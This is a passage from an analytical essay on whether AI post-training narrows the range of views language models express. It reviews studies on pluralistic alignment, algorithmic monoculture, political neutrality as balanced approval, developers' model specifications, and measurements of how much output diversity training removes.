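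Distinguishing intended from unintended narrowing is useful, but it does not settle which narrowing is legitimate. A company could deliberately remove a defensible view to please a government or avoid bad publicity, and an unintended loss can be harmless, as when a model drops a pet phrase. The safety argument justifies removing an answer only if that answer is dangerous. It justifies removing endorsements of cruelty, but not either verdict about the friend, since a thoughtful person could give either one without endangering anybody. Rios-Sialer suggests that evaluators decide in advance which differences must survive training and then track them. If developers published such a list, outsiders could check whether a loss was planned.

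### What changing the raters does to safety

Some defenders may worry that giving weight to more outlooks would make assistants less safe. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) partly tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had a model without safety filters answer gender-related questions from existing test sets, sometimes telling it to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. They selected 1,761 question-and-reply pairs, and 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five pairs on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

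People who rated the same reply disagreed in 85.3% of cases. Some of the disagreement was associated with gender, politics and race. Men had about 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants.

The team next trained seven fairly small models with DPO on one group's ratings at a time, and GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Using liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and using white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.6. These differences are real but modest compared with the 24.2-point drop in toxicity from training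 on everyone's ratings. The emotional awareness scores are also hard to interpret, because GPT-4o-mini's own standard may be closer to that of the liberal and white raters.

The treatment of disagreement made a bigger difference than the choice of group:

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 24.2 |
| Average rating for each reply | 22.9 |
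| Majority rating | 15.8 |
| First rater's rating only | 14.6 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative and that including more views improves safety. Some of the gap may reflect the amount of data, since there were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings but only 1,761 replies to take a majority on, and raters agreed fully on only about 15% of those replies. But the amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because averaging also leaves one label per reply and did almost as well as keeping every rating.

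This is decent evidence that developers can keep a model civil without ignoring dissenting raters, but not that varied verdicts are safe. A model can be polite while always taking the same side. The study also did not measure variety across samples, because the team set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most probable continuation each time.

### Quality

A thousand replies from a base model will include some that are off topic, some that misread the question and some that invent facts, such as a rule about housing benefit. An assistant that no longer produces these replies has a narrower range of answers, but the missing replies were not worth keeping. Defenders of narrowing say that much of the measured fall in diversity comes from losing replies like these.

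Whether narrowing matters seems to depend on the request. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides requests into eight types and specifies what counts as a meaningful difference for each. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem should reach the same result but may use different methods, while two riddles should differ in more than vocabulary. Pushing for variety on every request can do damage, for instance if a model misstates history to avoid repeating itself.

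To check this scheme, 22 people judged whether pairs of GPT-4o replies differed meaningfully. Across 105 pairs, the ratings of language models given the relevant definition of a difference correlated with the majority's judgements at 0.90 or above, compared with about 0.8 for embedding similarity and about 0.65 for vocabulary. Studies that rely on vocabulary alone may therefore be counting a good deal of variety that readers do not care about, as defenders of narrowing suspect.

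However, Jain and colleagues also challenge the assumption that variety reduces quality. They argue that the apparent trade-off may arise because researchers apply one definition of diversity and one of quality to every task. Using definitions suited to each task, they found that a model could offer more meaningful variety without the expected loss of quality. If that holds generally, the quality argument justifies less narrowing than it first appears to.

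Their scheme does not help much with moral questions. It puts all requests for advice or opinions into one type, with "What is a good Mother's day gift?" as the example, and counts different views on any of them as meaningful variety. By that definition, a defence of slavery would add meaningful variety to a set of replies about whether slavery was wrong. The quality argument needs evidence about which views disappear and whether they were any good.

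### Monoculture: exclusion and agency

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) assess three objections to monoculture itself, concerning exclusion, agency and information, and conclude that it is less troubling than its critics suppose. Their paper is mainly about hiring, with some extension to lending and college admissions, and leaves criminal justice to future work. Its arguments may therefore not all apply to moral advice.

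According to the exclusion objection, if all employers use the same algorithm, a candidate rejected by one employer will be rejected by all of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is roughly fixed. Once the first employer has hired the top candidate, the runner-up becomes the next employer's top choice, so the same number of people end up without work as when each employer uses its own algorithm.

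Critics can respond that a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole social group. If 100 candidates apply to 90 firms with one job each, one algorithm is much more likely to rank every member of a group in the bottom ten than 90 different algorithms are to all do so. But with 90 algorithms, people can miss out without being near the bottom of any list. If each firm has a different favourite, a candidate whom all 90 rank second gets no job.

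None of this protects a minority view about the friend. One assistant recommending silence doesn't stop the next from recommending it too, so a view that every assistant ranks second is never recommended. Hedden and Raghavan accept that film awards work the same way. Every jury can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking would probably exclude more actors than separate rankings would. They add that if one actor really was the best, perhaps that actor should win everything, which is the defender's point about settled questions. They also expect competition to encourage different choices, since nobody would watch a second ceremony with the same winners. Companies that sell assistants might have a similar motive to differ, but the models Zhang and colleagues tested showed little sign of it in English.

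Another version of the objection is that fairness may require people's chances to match the strength of their claims, which an all-or-nothing ranking never achieves. Hedden and Raghavan point out that such a ranking can still be closer to the ideal than a compromise. If the fair chances are 90% and 10%, giving 100% and 0% misses by 10 points, while an even split misses by 40. The same applies to verdicts if the aim is to match the proportions found among people, but only when opinion is more lopsided than 75 to 25. At 60 to 40, always giving the majority's verdict misses by 40 points and an even split by 10.

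The agency objection is that when every decision-maker uses the same algorithm, applicants may be unable to improve their chances, or may find the algorithm too easy to game. Hedden and Raghavan find considerations on both sides. For example, separate algorithms favor people who can send many applications, who tend to be wealthier. Most of this is irrelevant to advice, since an assistant does not select its users. One part still applies, because a second opinion is worth less when every adviser gives the same one.

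Monoculture also makes biases easier to detect, because outcomes depend on one algorithm. The same advantage applies to AI assistants. If an assistant gives everyone the same verdict, critics can find, quote and dispute it, whereas a slant spread across thousands of human advisers is hard to see.

### Monoculture: information

Hedden and Raghavan concede most to the objection that relying on one algorithm loses information. Independent judges make different mistakes, so together they know more than any one of them. In the paper's simulations, firms chose among 1,000 candidates whose quality they could estimate only with error. Firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. This is a reason to prefer several algorithms to a single one, provided that the single algorithm is no better than each of the others.

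Defenders of convergence have three replies. First, real judges share biases, so their mistakes cancel out less than in the models. Second, a single system could pool the many estimates, though it may not be practical to build. In the simulations, firms that shared the average of all the estimates did best. Third, an employer can profit by finding good candidates its rivals overlook, so it has a reason to look for information of its own.

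In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the damage when firms choose their own sources of advice. In a stable market, where no firm would gain by switching its source, the people hired are worth at least half as much in total as they would be under the best possible choice of sources. The proof considers the people firms would hire under that best choice. If earlier firms in the stable market have already hired enough of them to make up half their total value, the market has secured half. Otherwise, more than half the value was still available, and firms switching to the best sources one at a time could expect to hire people worth at least that much in total. Since no firm gains by switching, the people they already hire must be worth at least as much.

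A loss of up to half is still large. The proof also requires that sources be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If biased sources violate this condition badly enough, the possible loss has no limit.

The replies about pooling and competition are weaker for moral advice. An employer finds out whether a hire worked out, but someone who chose not to report a friend doesn't find out whether that was right. People who disagree about the case also share no scale on which averaging could reduce error, so averaging "report her" and "leave it alone" gives either the majority's verdict or no verdict. The reply about shared biases still applies, because several assistants trained on the same text would add little information to what one provides.

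Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that it explores too little. In their model, people arrive one after another and choose between two options with unknown success rates, each picking the option with the better record so far. If the better option has bad luck early on, people stop trying it and never discover their mistake. Separate groups with separate records are less prone to this, because one group's bad luck does not mislead the others. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single shared record is more likely to leave society wrong about which option is better.

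Hedden and Raghavan reply that in hiring, a person can hold only one job, so firms must try lower-ranked candidates anyway. Even so, separate algorithms did better in their simulations than a shared one of equal quality. Their reply does not apply to advice, because any number of people can follow the same recommendation. The theorem assumes this, and they say that where the assumption holds there is "a strong reason to favor polyculture", meaning the use of many different algorithms. But they also note that a small share of people who ignore the recommendations can explore enough for everyone.

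The theorem also assumes that people can see how each choice turned out, which is true for some moral advice. If enough people talk to a friend who is making a false claim before deciding whether to report her, others can learn how often the friend drops the claim and how often the friendship ends. If every assistant advises against talking first, few will find out. But people can't learn from outcomes whether loyalty to a friend matters more than fairness to other claimants.

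## The case for one stable answer that reports several views

Even if no outcome can show whether loyalty to a friend matters more than fairness to other claimants, an assistant can explain to everyone who asks why people disagree. Each time, it would give the case for reporting the friend, for staying silent and for talking to her first. It might then recommend something ("probably leave it alone, though it's close") or leave the choice to the user. This third position allows every reply to give the same verdict, or none, as long as each covers a broad range of considerations whenever the question is contested.

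A stable answer that reports several views gives two people with the same dilemma the same advice, as defenders of consistency want. It also shows both of them the minority's reasons, which answers much of the argument from erasure. If the verdict instead varied from one reply to the next, the two could get different advice, and each would still read only one side's case.

### Overton and distributional pluralism

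Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave names to variety within one answer and variety across answers. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The reasonable answers to a question make up its Overton window, a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A reply has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole window. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. In symbols,

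P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where the left side is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, and the right side is the share of people in population g who give that answer.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference between Overton and distributional pluralism with an invented poll on whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Half the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change. A reply that explains all three positions achieves Overton pluralism, and so do a thousand copies of it. Distributional pluralism requires that, of a thousand replies, about 500 favour broad expansion, 300 favour exemptions and 200 favour no change. Those verdicts have an entropy of 1.03, while identical replies always have an entropy of zero and so can match the residents only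 if the residents are unanimous.

A model can also pass the distributional test while each reply ignores the other two positions. Sorensen and colleagues accept that distributional and Overton pluralism can conflict, and they recommend them for different uses. Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents. It suits a general assistant less well, because nobody has settled which population the assistant should match, and because a model that copies a population will repeat its harmful opinions as often as people hold them. They see more promise in Overton pluralism for advice, since reading several judgements gives people a reason to deliberate.

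This distinction limits what some of the evidence on narrowing can show. Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on survey questions, and in nearly every comparison the post-trained version was further from people's answers. For Gemma 7B, a small Google model, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where zero is a perfect match. But these were multiple-choice questions, which leave no room to report several views. The result therefore shows a loss of distributional pluralism, but not whether longer replies cover fewer considerations after post-training.

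### What developers and the US government ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first edition in May 2024, listed "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, as long as the model does not promote an agenda.

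OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the edition is reorganised around five values, including honesty and respect for people's ability to decide for themselves. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed rules on style but kept objectivity as one of the firmer rules, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, which Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism. The model should not adopt one merely because it guesses that the user would like to hear it, since an assistant that did so could end up giving each user only their own side.

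Some subjects get a one-sided answer. In its October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to discourage a user who is thinking of joining ISIS and to refuse to list reasons for putting Christians into camps. It also approves a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy is harmful, on the ground that major medical bodies have found it to lack scientific validity. The user in that example asked for the argument, so the example shows that the model may take this side on request, but not what the model should say to someone who simply asks about the practice.

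In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so these boundaries have probably not moved far. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. That gap matters here because the difficult cases include questions that some people consider settled and others contested.

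OpenAI's stated reason is about its own authority. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society. The passage is about which instructions a model should follow, but the same worry applies to a model that gives hundreds of millions of people one verdict on abortion.

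Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude compares it to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people on all sides of deep disagreements. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and should not volunteer opinions on heated political issues. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people will not welcome it.

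A White House order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, also requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful about facts and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order does not require each answer to include several views. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma, whereas the largest study of neutrality in AI answers includes DEI among its contested issues, so a demand for neutrality means little unless the term is defined.

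### Neutrality as equal approval

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a definition that researchers can test by asking people. They define a neutral answer as the one with maximum equal approval, which they find in two steps. First, they discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Second, they choose the answer on the frontier for which the two sides' approval is closest:

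neutral answer = the y on the frontier that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|,

where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval scores. Without the first step, an answer that both sides disliked equally would count as neutral.

The team built a dataset called PARETO to test the idea on 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They chose questions of policy, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. For each issue they took ten prompts from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour to strongly against. Five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, answered each prompt in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote three more answers to each prompt, one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.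 This produced 1,600 responses, eight for each of the 200 prompts.

The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each gave their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. For every answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. The team converted these to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average rating was a little below "agree" (0.75), not that 68% of people approved.

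| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues on which it best met the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Conservative side only (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
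| Liberal side only (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

Liberals and conservatives approved of Grok's usual answers almost equally, but both preferred the balanced answer, so Grok's were on the frontier for only 5% of issues. Liberals approved of the other four models' usual answers more than conservatives did, although on a few issues, such as school vouchers, conservatives were the more approving side for most of the models.

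On average, people hardly penalized an assistant for including the other side's case. Compared with an answer written wholly from their own side, the balanced answer lost less than 10% of approval on either side, and agreement that the answer was "fair" fell by 2% at most. Approval fell more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on cutting police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to any mention of the other side, because every balanced answer gave each side one paragraph. That explanation is plausible, but approval could also fall if the paragraph for one's own side was poorly argued, even though both sides got equal space.

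This is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can accept the same answer to it. It is weaker evidence about what happens when people ask an assistant their own questions, because participants rated replies to strangers' posts. The study also used only one reply per prompt from each model or version, so it did not measure whether answers stay stable across repeated tries. GPT 5.4 was instructed to write the balanced answers, and its usual answers had the widest gap between the two sides of any model's.

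### Approval is not accuracy

Both sides can approve of a wrong answer, and one side can reject an answer because it contains a fact that hurts its case. Stray and colleagues reply that most live controversies depend partly on values, so no answer to them is simply correct. They also expect the definition to favour accuracy, because people will mark down misleading arguments from their opponents. They cite evidence that partisan motives help crowds check facts, but present this expectation as a hypothesis for future work.

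The reply is weakest where an honest answer would favour one side. Stray and colleagues say better arguments should persuade people, and they reject the idea that a neutral assistant should never persuade anyone, since such an assistant would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. But they also cite research showing that people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. If so, including a true fact that damages one side's case may lower that side's approval of the answer, and a developer who trains for equal approval would have a reason to leave the fact out.

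Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, and suggest that a reply could state how much support or certainty each view has. In 2024 they thought models did this poorly. One contributor to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, would go further and separate facts from values instead of presenting "both sides". In the friend's case, the assistant would state flatly what the benefit rules require and what penalty she faces, and would present only the choice between loyalty and fairness as open. This seems better than two matching paragraphs, because the assistant would no longer present an error about the rules as one side's opinion. But it would have to know which parts of a dispute are factual, and people often disagree about that too.

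### The template is uniform too

A critic of narrowing could object that a standard two-sided reply replaces one uniform answer with another. Training can enforce that uniformity. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for covering a list of reference views, keeping those views distinct, and following a fixed format in which each line begins "In the perspective of". On their measure of coverage, a model with three billion parameters scored 27.2 when simply told to give several views and 46.7 after training. However, the reference views came from a machine-generated dataset that people then reviewed, so a high score partly reflects agreement with another model about the range of views.

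Defenders can rightly reply that repeated wording erases nobody's view, but a template also repeats its choice of considerations. Suppose that eight considerations bear on reporting the friend and that the standard reply always contains the same four. People could compare any number of replies without learning of the other four. If each reply instead contained four of the eight chosen at random, five people who compared replies would miss any given consideration only about 3% of the time. An assistant could therefore keep its verdict stable and vary its less central considerations, which would preserve some of the variety that critics value without giving two people opposite advice.

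Templates can also be used where they do not belong, and some evidence suggests that post-training already pushes models towards "both sides". In PARETO, people strongly disliked only 4% of balanced answers, against 14% of one-sided ones, but those who did complained more often of false balance. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". The participant may be wrong about vouchers, but the same complaint would be justified if an assistant gave a balanced answer on whether to humiliate a child for spilling milk.

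### Someone must choose the views

Every version of this position requires a list of views to report, and a view left off the list will be missing from the answers, just as if training had removed it. Stray and colleagues chose their 20 issues by hand and assumed two sides to each. For wider use, they suggest that if an answer has room for k positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population should find its position represented. With room for four, the threshold is 25%. Mill's motion to give women the vote won 27% of the votes cast in Parliament in 1867. In a population divided like that Parliament, his position would be guaranteed a place in an answer with four positions but not in an answer with three, where the threshold is about 33%.

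The rule counts people and takes no account of how good their reasons are, as Stray and colleagues acknowledge. It can therefore exclude a new idea that has few supporters yet, and include a popular mistake. They accept the second consequence, except in cases such as incitement to violence, because they think that a faction shut out of public debate is likely to turn against democracy. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer has the same feature, since wide agreement is enough to qualify. (Whether the quality of the reasons should decide instead is a matter for the criteria that separate settled from contested questions.)

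Equal approval also gives a small side as much weight as a large one. Some critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal groups alike preserves the stronger group's advantage. Stray and colleagues answer that the weaker group is often the smaller one, so equal weight helps it, and that people frequently disagree about which side has more power.

Applying a published rule still takes judgement. OpenAI asked members of the public to rank four replies to each prompt and compared their rankings with those of a model told to apply the Spec. It cautioned that the Spec leaves so much open that the result depends partly on which model interprets it. Researchers have also done little to check whose views a several-sided answer covers. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralism in language models and found four that tested Overton pluralism against the views of a defined group of people.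 All four used a general population, and none checked whether an answer covered the range of views within a particular country or social group.

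## Does training remove defensible views or only poor answers?

Researchers can find out what post-training removes by asking a model the same questions before and after it and comparing the answers. Defenders of narrowing are right that little of value was lost if the missing answers are confused or off topic, but critics are right that the loss is real if those answers include defensible views. Researchers have made parts of this comparison but have separated good answers from bad ones most carefully on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

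### From short verdicts to long answers

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) ran an early direct test in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They compared Llama 2 7B, a small base model from Meta, with the chat model Meta trained from it. Both models answered 434 yes-or-no questions on which sources conflict and 50 open-ended questions, such as who was the greatest woman in history. The team drew five replies to each question and measured similarity by the share of word stems two replies had in common. GPT-4 rated each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

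On the yes-or-no questions, average similarity rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model, and helpfulness rose from 2.21 to 4.78. The average reply also grew from 37 words to 412.

Lake and colleagues then looked at what the chat model had left out. For each question, GPT-4 rated how fully a chat reply covered each of five replies from the base model, and separately rated how helpful each base reply was. When the chat reply left out much of a base reply, that base reply was usually unhelpful. In the paper's example, one omitted reply is a fragment of computer data.

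GPT-4 also sorted the replies to the yes-or-no questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model mostly gave both sides, and its five replies to a question tended to take the same stance. The chat model's replies therefore differed less from one another, but each one presented more views (Overton pluralism). A view that the chat model no longer gives as its verdict may still appear among the considerations it mentions.

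This is good evidence that a fall in diversity can come with more informative answers. It is weaker evidence that no defensible view disappeared, because GPT-4 rated how helpful the replies were, not the merit of their views. "Yes, report her" is an unhelpful reply to someone agonising over the friend who kept claiming housing benefit, but the view is defensible. The base model often gave short, blunt replies, so many views could have disappeared along with the only reply that expressed them, even if every lost reply scored badly. The paper's main results on omitted content also come from the 50 open-ended questions, many of which ask for information or suggestions. And five replies are too few to reveal rare views reliably, since a view that the base model gives 5% of the time has only a 23% chance of appearing in five replies.

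Some of the 434 questions are factual, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. A move from "no" to "both" on that question is false balance rather than a gain in pluralism. The models are also small and old. GPT-4's ratings may favour long replies in the style of other assistants, although Lake and colleagues checked a small sample and generally agreed with the rankings.

### How much variety disappears on contested topics

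*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured the loss on newer models and at a larger scale. It compared 13 seven-billion-parameter checkpoints (saved versions) of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 replies to each prompt. The Think models, which learned to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct models, which learned to answer directly, went through the full sequence of imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

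On average, Think kept 38% of the base model's semantic diversity, measured with embeddings, and Instruct kept 34%. The RL-Zero models kept 93%. Instruct started from a Think checkpoint that imitation had already made less diverse. Imitating a wider range of sources restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Telling Think to answer without reasoning did not restore it.

The loss was especially large on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics. There both full lines lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity. The other measures tell a different story:

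| Measure on PRISM | Base | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity (embeddings) | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.37 to 0.40 |
| Variety of words and phrases | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Contradiction between replies | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.06 to 1.09 |
| Preferred to the base model's reply | n/a | 94% | 91% | 52% to 63% |

Vocabulary became much more varied, while meaning, as measured by embeddings, became much less varied. The contradiction score comes from a model that classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. It is near 0 when replies imply each other, 1 when they are neutral, and above 1 when they contradict each other more than they agree. The score barely changed, though it should have dropped far if every Think reply had reached the same verdict for the same reasons.

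This could mean that Think still takes different stances, or only that it is incoherent, and the paper says it can't tell which. The result could also come from the method, which compares the first sentence of one reply with the first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on. In replies that average about 700 words, sentences in the same position will often be about different things, which pushes the score towards neutral. So neither the 78% nor the contradiction score shows whether one side of any dispute went missing. The paper acknowledges that it can detect narrowing but can't identify which perspectives are lost.

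Defenders of the narrowing can cite the last row of the table, where GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, strongly preferred the narrowed replies. The RL-Zero models kept their variety but were only a little better than the base model, at least on PRISM. Their 93% therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning can turn a base model into a good adviser without narrowing it. The training may have preserved variety because it changed the models so little.

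Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, asked base and post-trained versions of five models for ten arguments about everyday dilemmas and public controversies, starting with the arguments for the most important values. Post-training made the order of values more consistent across ten samples. The order was more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on controversies such as crime and technology. This suggests that training stabilizes models' priorities as well as their wording, although a value that is always ranked fourth still appears in the answer.

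### Separating mistakes from good answers

The Olmo 3 study also offers a way to divide the lost variety into mistakes and good answers. A program marks each of the 16 replies right or wrong. The researchers then calculate how different the replies are from one another, first among all 16 and then among the right ones only. If training had merely stopped the model from making mistakes, the first figure would fall and the second would stay where it was. Any fall in the second is what the paper calls genuine narrowing. Its share of the loss is

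(D_right before − D_right after) / (D_all before − D_all after),

where D_all is the average dissimilarity among all replies and D_right the average among right ones.

On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the base model's replies had an average dissimilarity of 0.411, but its correct replies averaged only 0.123, so most of its variety came from programs that failed. After full training, the Instruct model scored 0.093 on all replies and 0.091 on correct ones. Dissimilarity fell by 0.318 overall and by 0.032 among correct answers, so narrowing among correct answers accounts for about 10% of the loss.

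The same calculation gives very different results on other tasks:

| Task | All replies, base → Instruct | Right replies, base → Instruct | Genuine narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
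| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives the shares as 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP, lower than the averages in its appendix imply. The two sets of figures may pool the models or problems differently. IFEval is highest and HumanEval lowest in both, so the broad finding holds, but the exact percentages are unreliable. The comparison is also imperfect because it only covers problems with at least two correct replies, and a weak base model produces those mainly on easier problems.

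The paper concludes that people who call narrowing harmful and people who call it quality control are both partly right, to degrees that depend on the task. That seems fair for these six tasks, all of which have answers that a program can check. PRISM is not among them because contested questions have no marking scheme, so neither 83% nor 38% estimates how much defensible opinion training removes. An IFEval reply counts as right if it follows instructions about format, so two right replies can differ in almost everything else. Moral advice also leaves room for several good answers, but it is not similar enough to IFEval for these results to provide an estimate.

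Much of the improvement in quality seems possible without the full loss of variety. Lake and colleagues also gave their base model three sample questions with well-written answers before each real question, without further training. On the yes-or-no questions, helpfulness rose to 4.00, which is 70% of the chat model's gain, while similarity rose to 0.23, only 32% of the chat model's increase. On the open-ended questions, the rises were 68% of the chat model's gain in helpfulness and 57% of its increase in similarity. Some of the remaining difference in similarity may reflect length, since the chat model wrote about twice as much and longer replies share more words.

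### Why both sides can cite the same results

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety is worth little unless the outputs are good, so they count only outputs that pass a quality test. They tested Llama models and their post-trained versions on 108 programming prompts that describe an input and let the model decide what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program passed if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input, and two programs counted as the same if all their results matched.

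By this measure, models trained on preferences or rewards were more diverse than base models or models trained only by imitation. But among the programs that passed, those from preference-trained models were more repetitive than those from imitation-trained models.

Training can increase the number of distinct working programs while reducing the proportion of working programs that are distinct. Suppose that 4 of a base model's 32 programs run, and each does something different. After training, 28 run, and they do 8 different things. The number of distinct working programs has doubled from 4 to 8, but their share of all working programs has dropped from 100% to 29%. A defender of narrowing can accurately cite the increase, and a critic can accurately cite the drop.

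The first comparison matters more to someone who wants a usable program. For contested questions, what matters most is whether the eight include the original four, and neither comparison shows this. Suppose the base model's four good answers about the friend included one sound case for reporting her, and the trained model's eight are all sound cases for silence. Training would then have doubled the number of good answers while removing a defensible view.

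The same problem affects a second experiment, in which GPT-4.1 mini judged the quality and overlap of stories written from 100 creative writing prompts. The score for each pair of stories was their quality multiplied by their dissimilarity. Post-trained models scored higher than base models, but when Shypula and colleagues left out quality, they found the post-trained models' stories much more alike. Such a score can rise because the prose improved. That is reasonable for judging a writing assistant, but a better-written case for the majority's view doesn't make up for losing the minority's view.

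Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a "poor" reply. Lake and colleagues call a reply poor if it is unhelpful, the Olmo 3 study if it is wrong, and Shypula and colleagues if it doesn't run or isn't well written. A defensible view can fail Lake's or Shypula's test because of how a base model happened to express it. The Olmo 3 study's test has no agreed meaning on a contested question.

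### Which ideas become rarer

*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) is more useful here than another measure of overall variety because it tracks which ideas disappear from answers about climate change. The researchers asked base and post-trained models from eight open families for a one-sentence description of the best or most promising concrete response to the problem. They used 64 wordings of the request and sampled each 50 times. GPT-5 mini picked out the key terms in each answer, and the team grouped these into 48 topics, first by hand for a sample and then automatically for the rest. In a manual check, 89% of the terms were in the right topic.

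Post-training made renewable energy much more common in answers and made nuclear energy, socio-political approaches and alternative economic systems rarer. The paper reports that renewable energy became about 45 times more likely to appear, but this figure is an odds ratio. If 10% of the base model's answers mentioned renewables, multiplying the odds by 45 would bring the share to 83%, about eight times as many. The figure also compares large post-trained models with small base models, so some of the change may come from model size.

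The team repeated the exercise with poverty and homelessness and found a similar pattern. Landlord reform was among the topics that appeared less often after training, with its odds falling by a factor of about 22. A drop of that size would take a topic from 20% of base answers to about 1%. The odds of universal basic income appearing rose by a factor of about 27, so training did not simply remove radical proposals.

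The study by Peter and colleagues gives critics their best evidence among studies that compare models before and after training. They measured relevant terms instead of whole replies, so gibberish can't explain much of what they found. Informed people defend nuclear power and landlord reform, so neither looks like an answer that quality control should remove. Nuclear power also appeared much more often in newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta than in the post-trained open models. That would be surprising if the open models had dropped it because it was a poor answer. But alternative economic systems became even rarer in the newer models.

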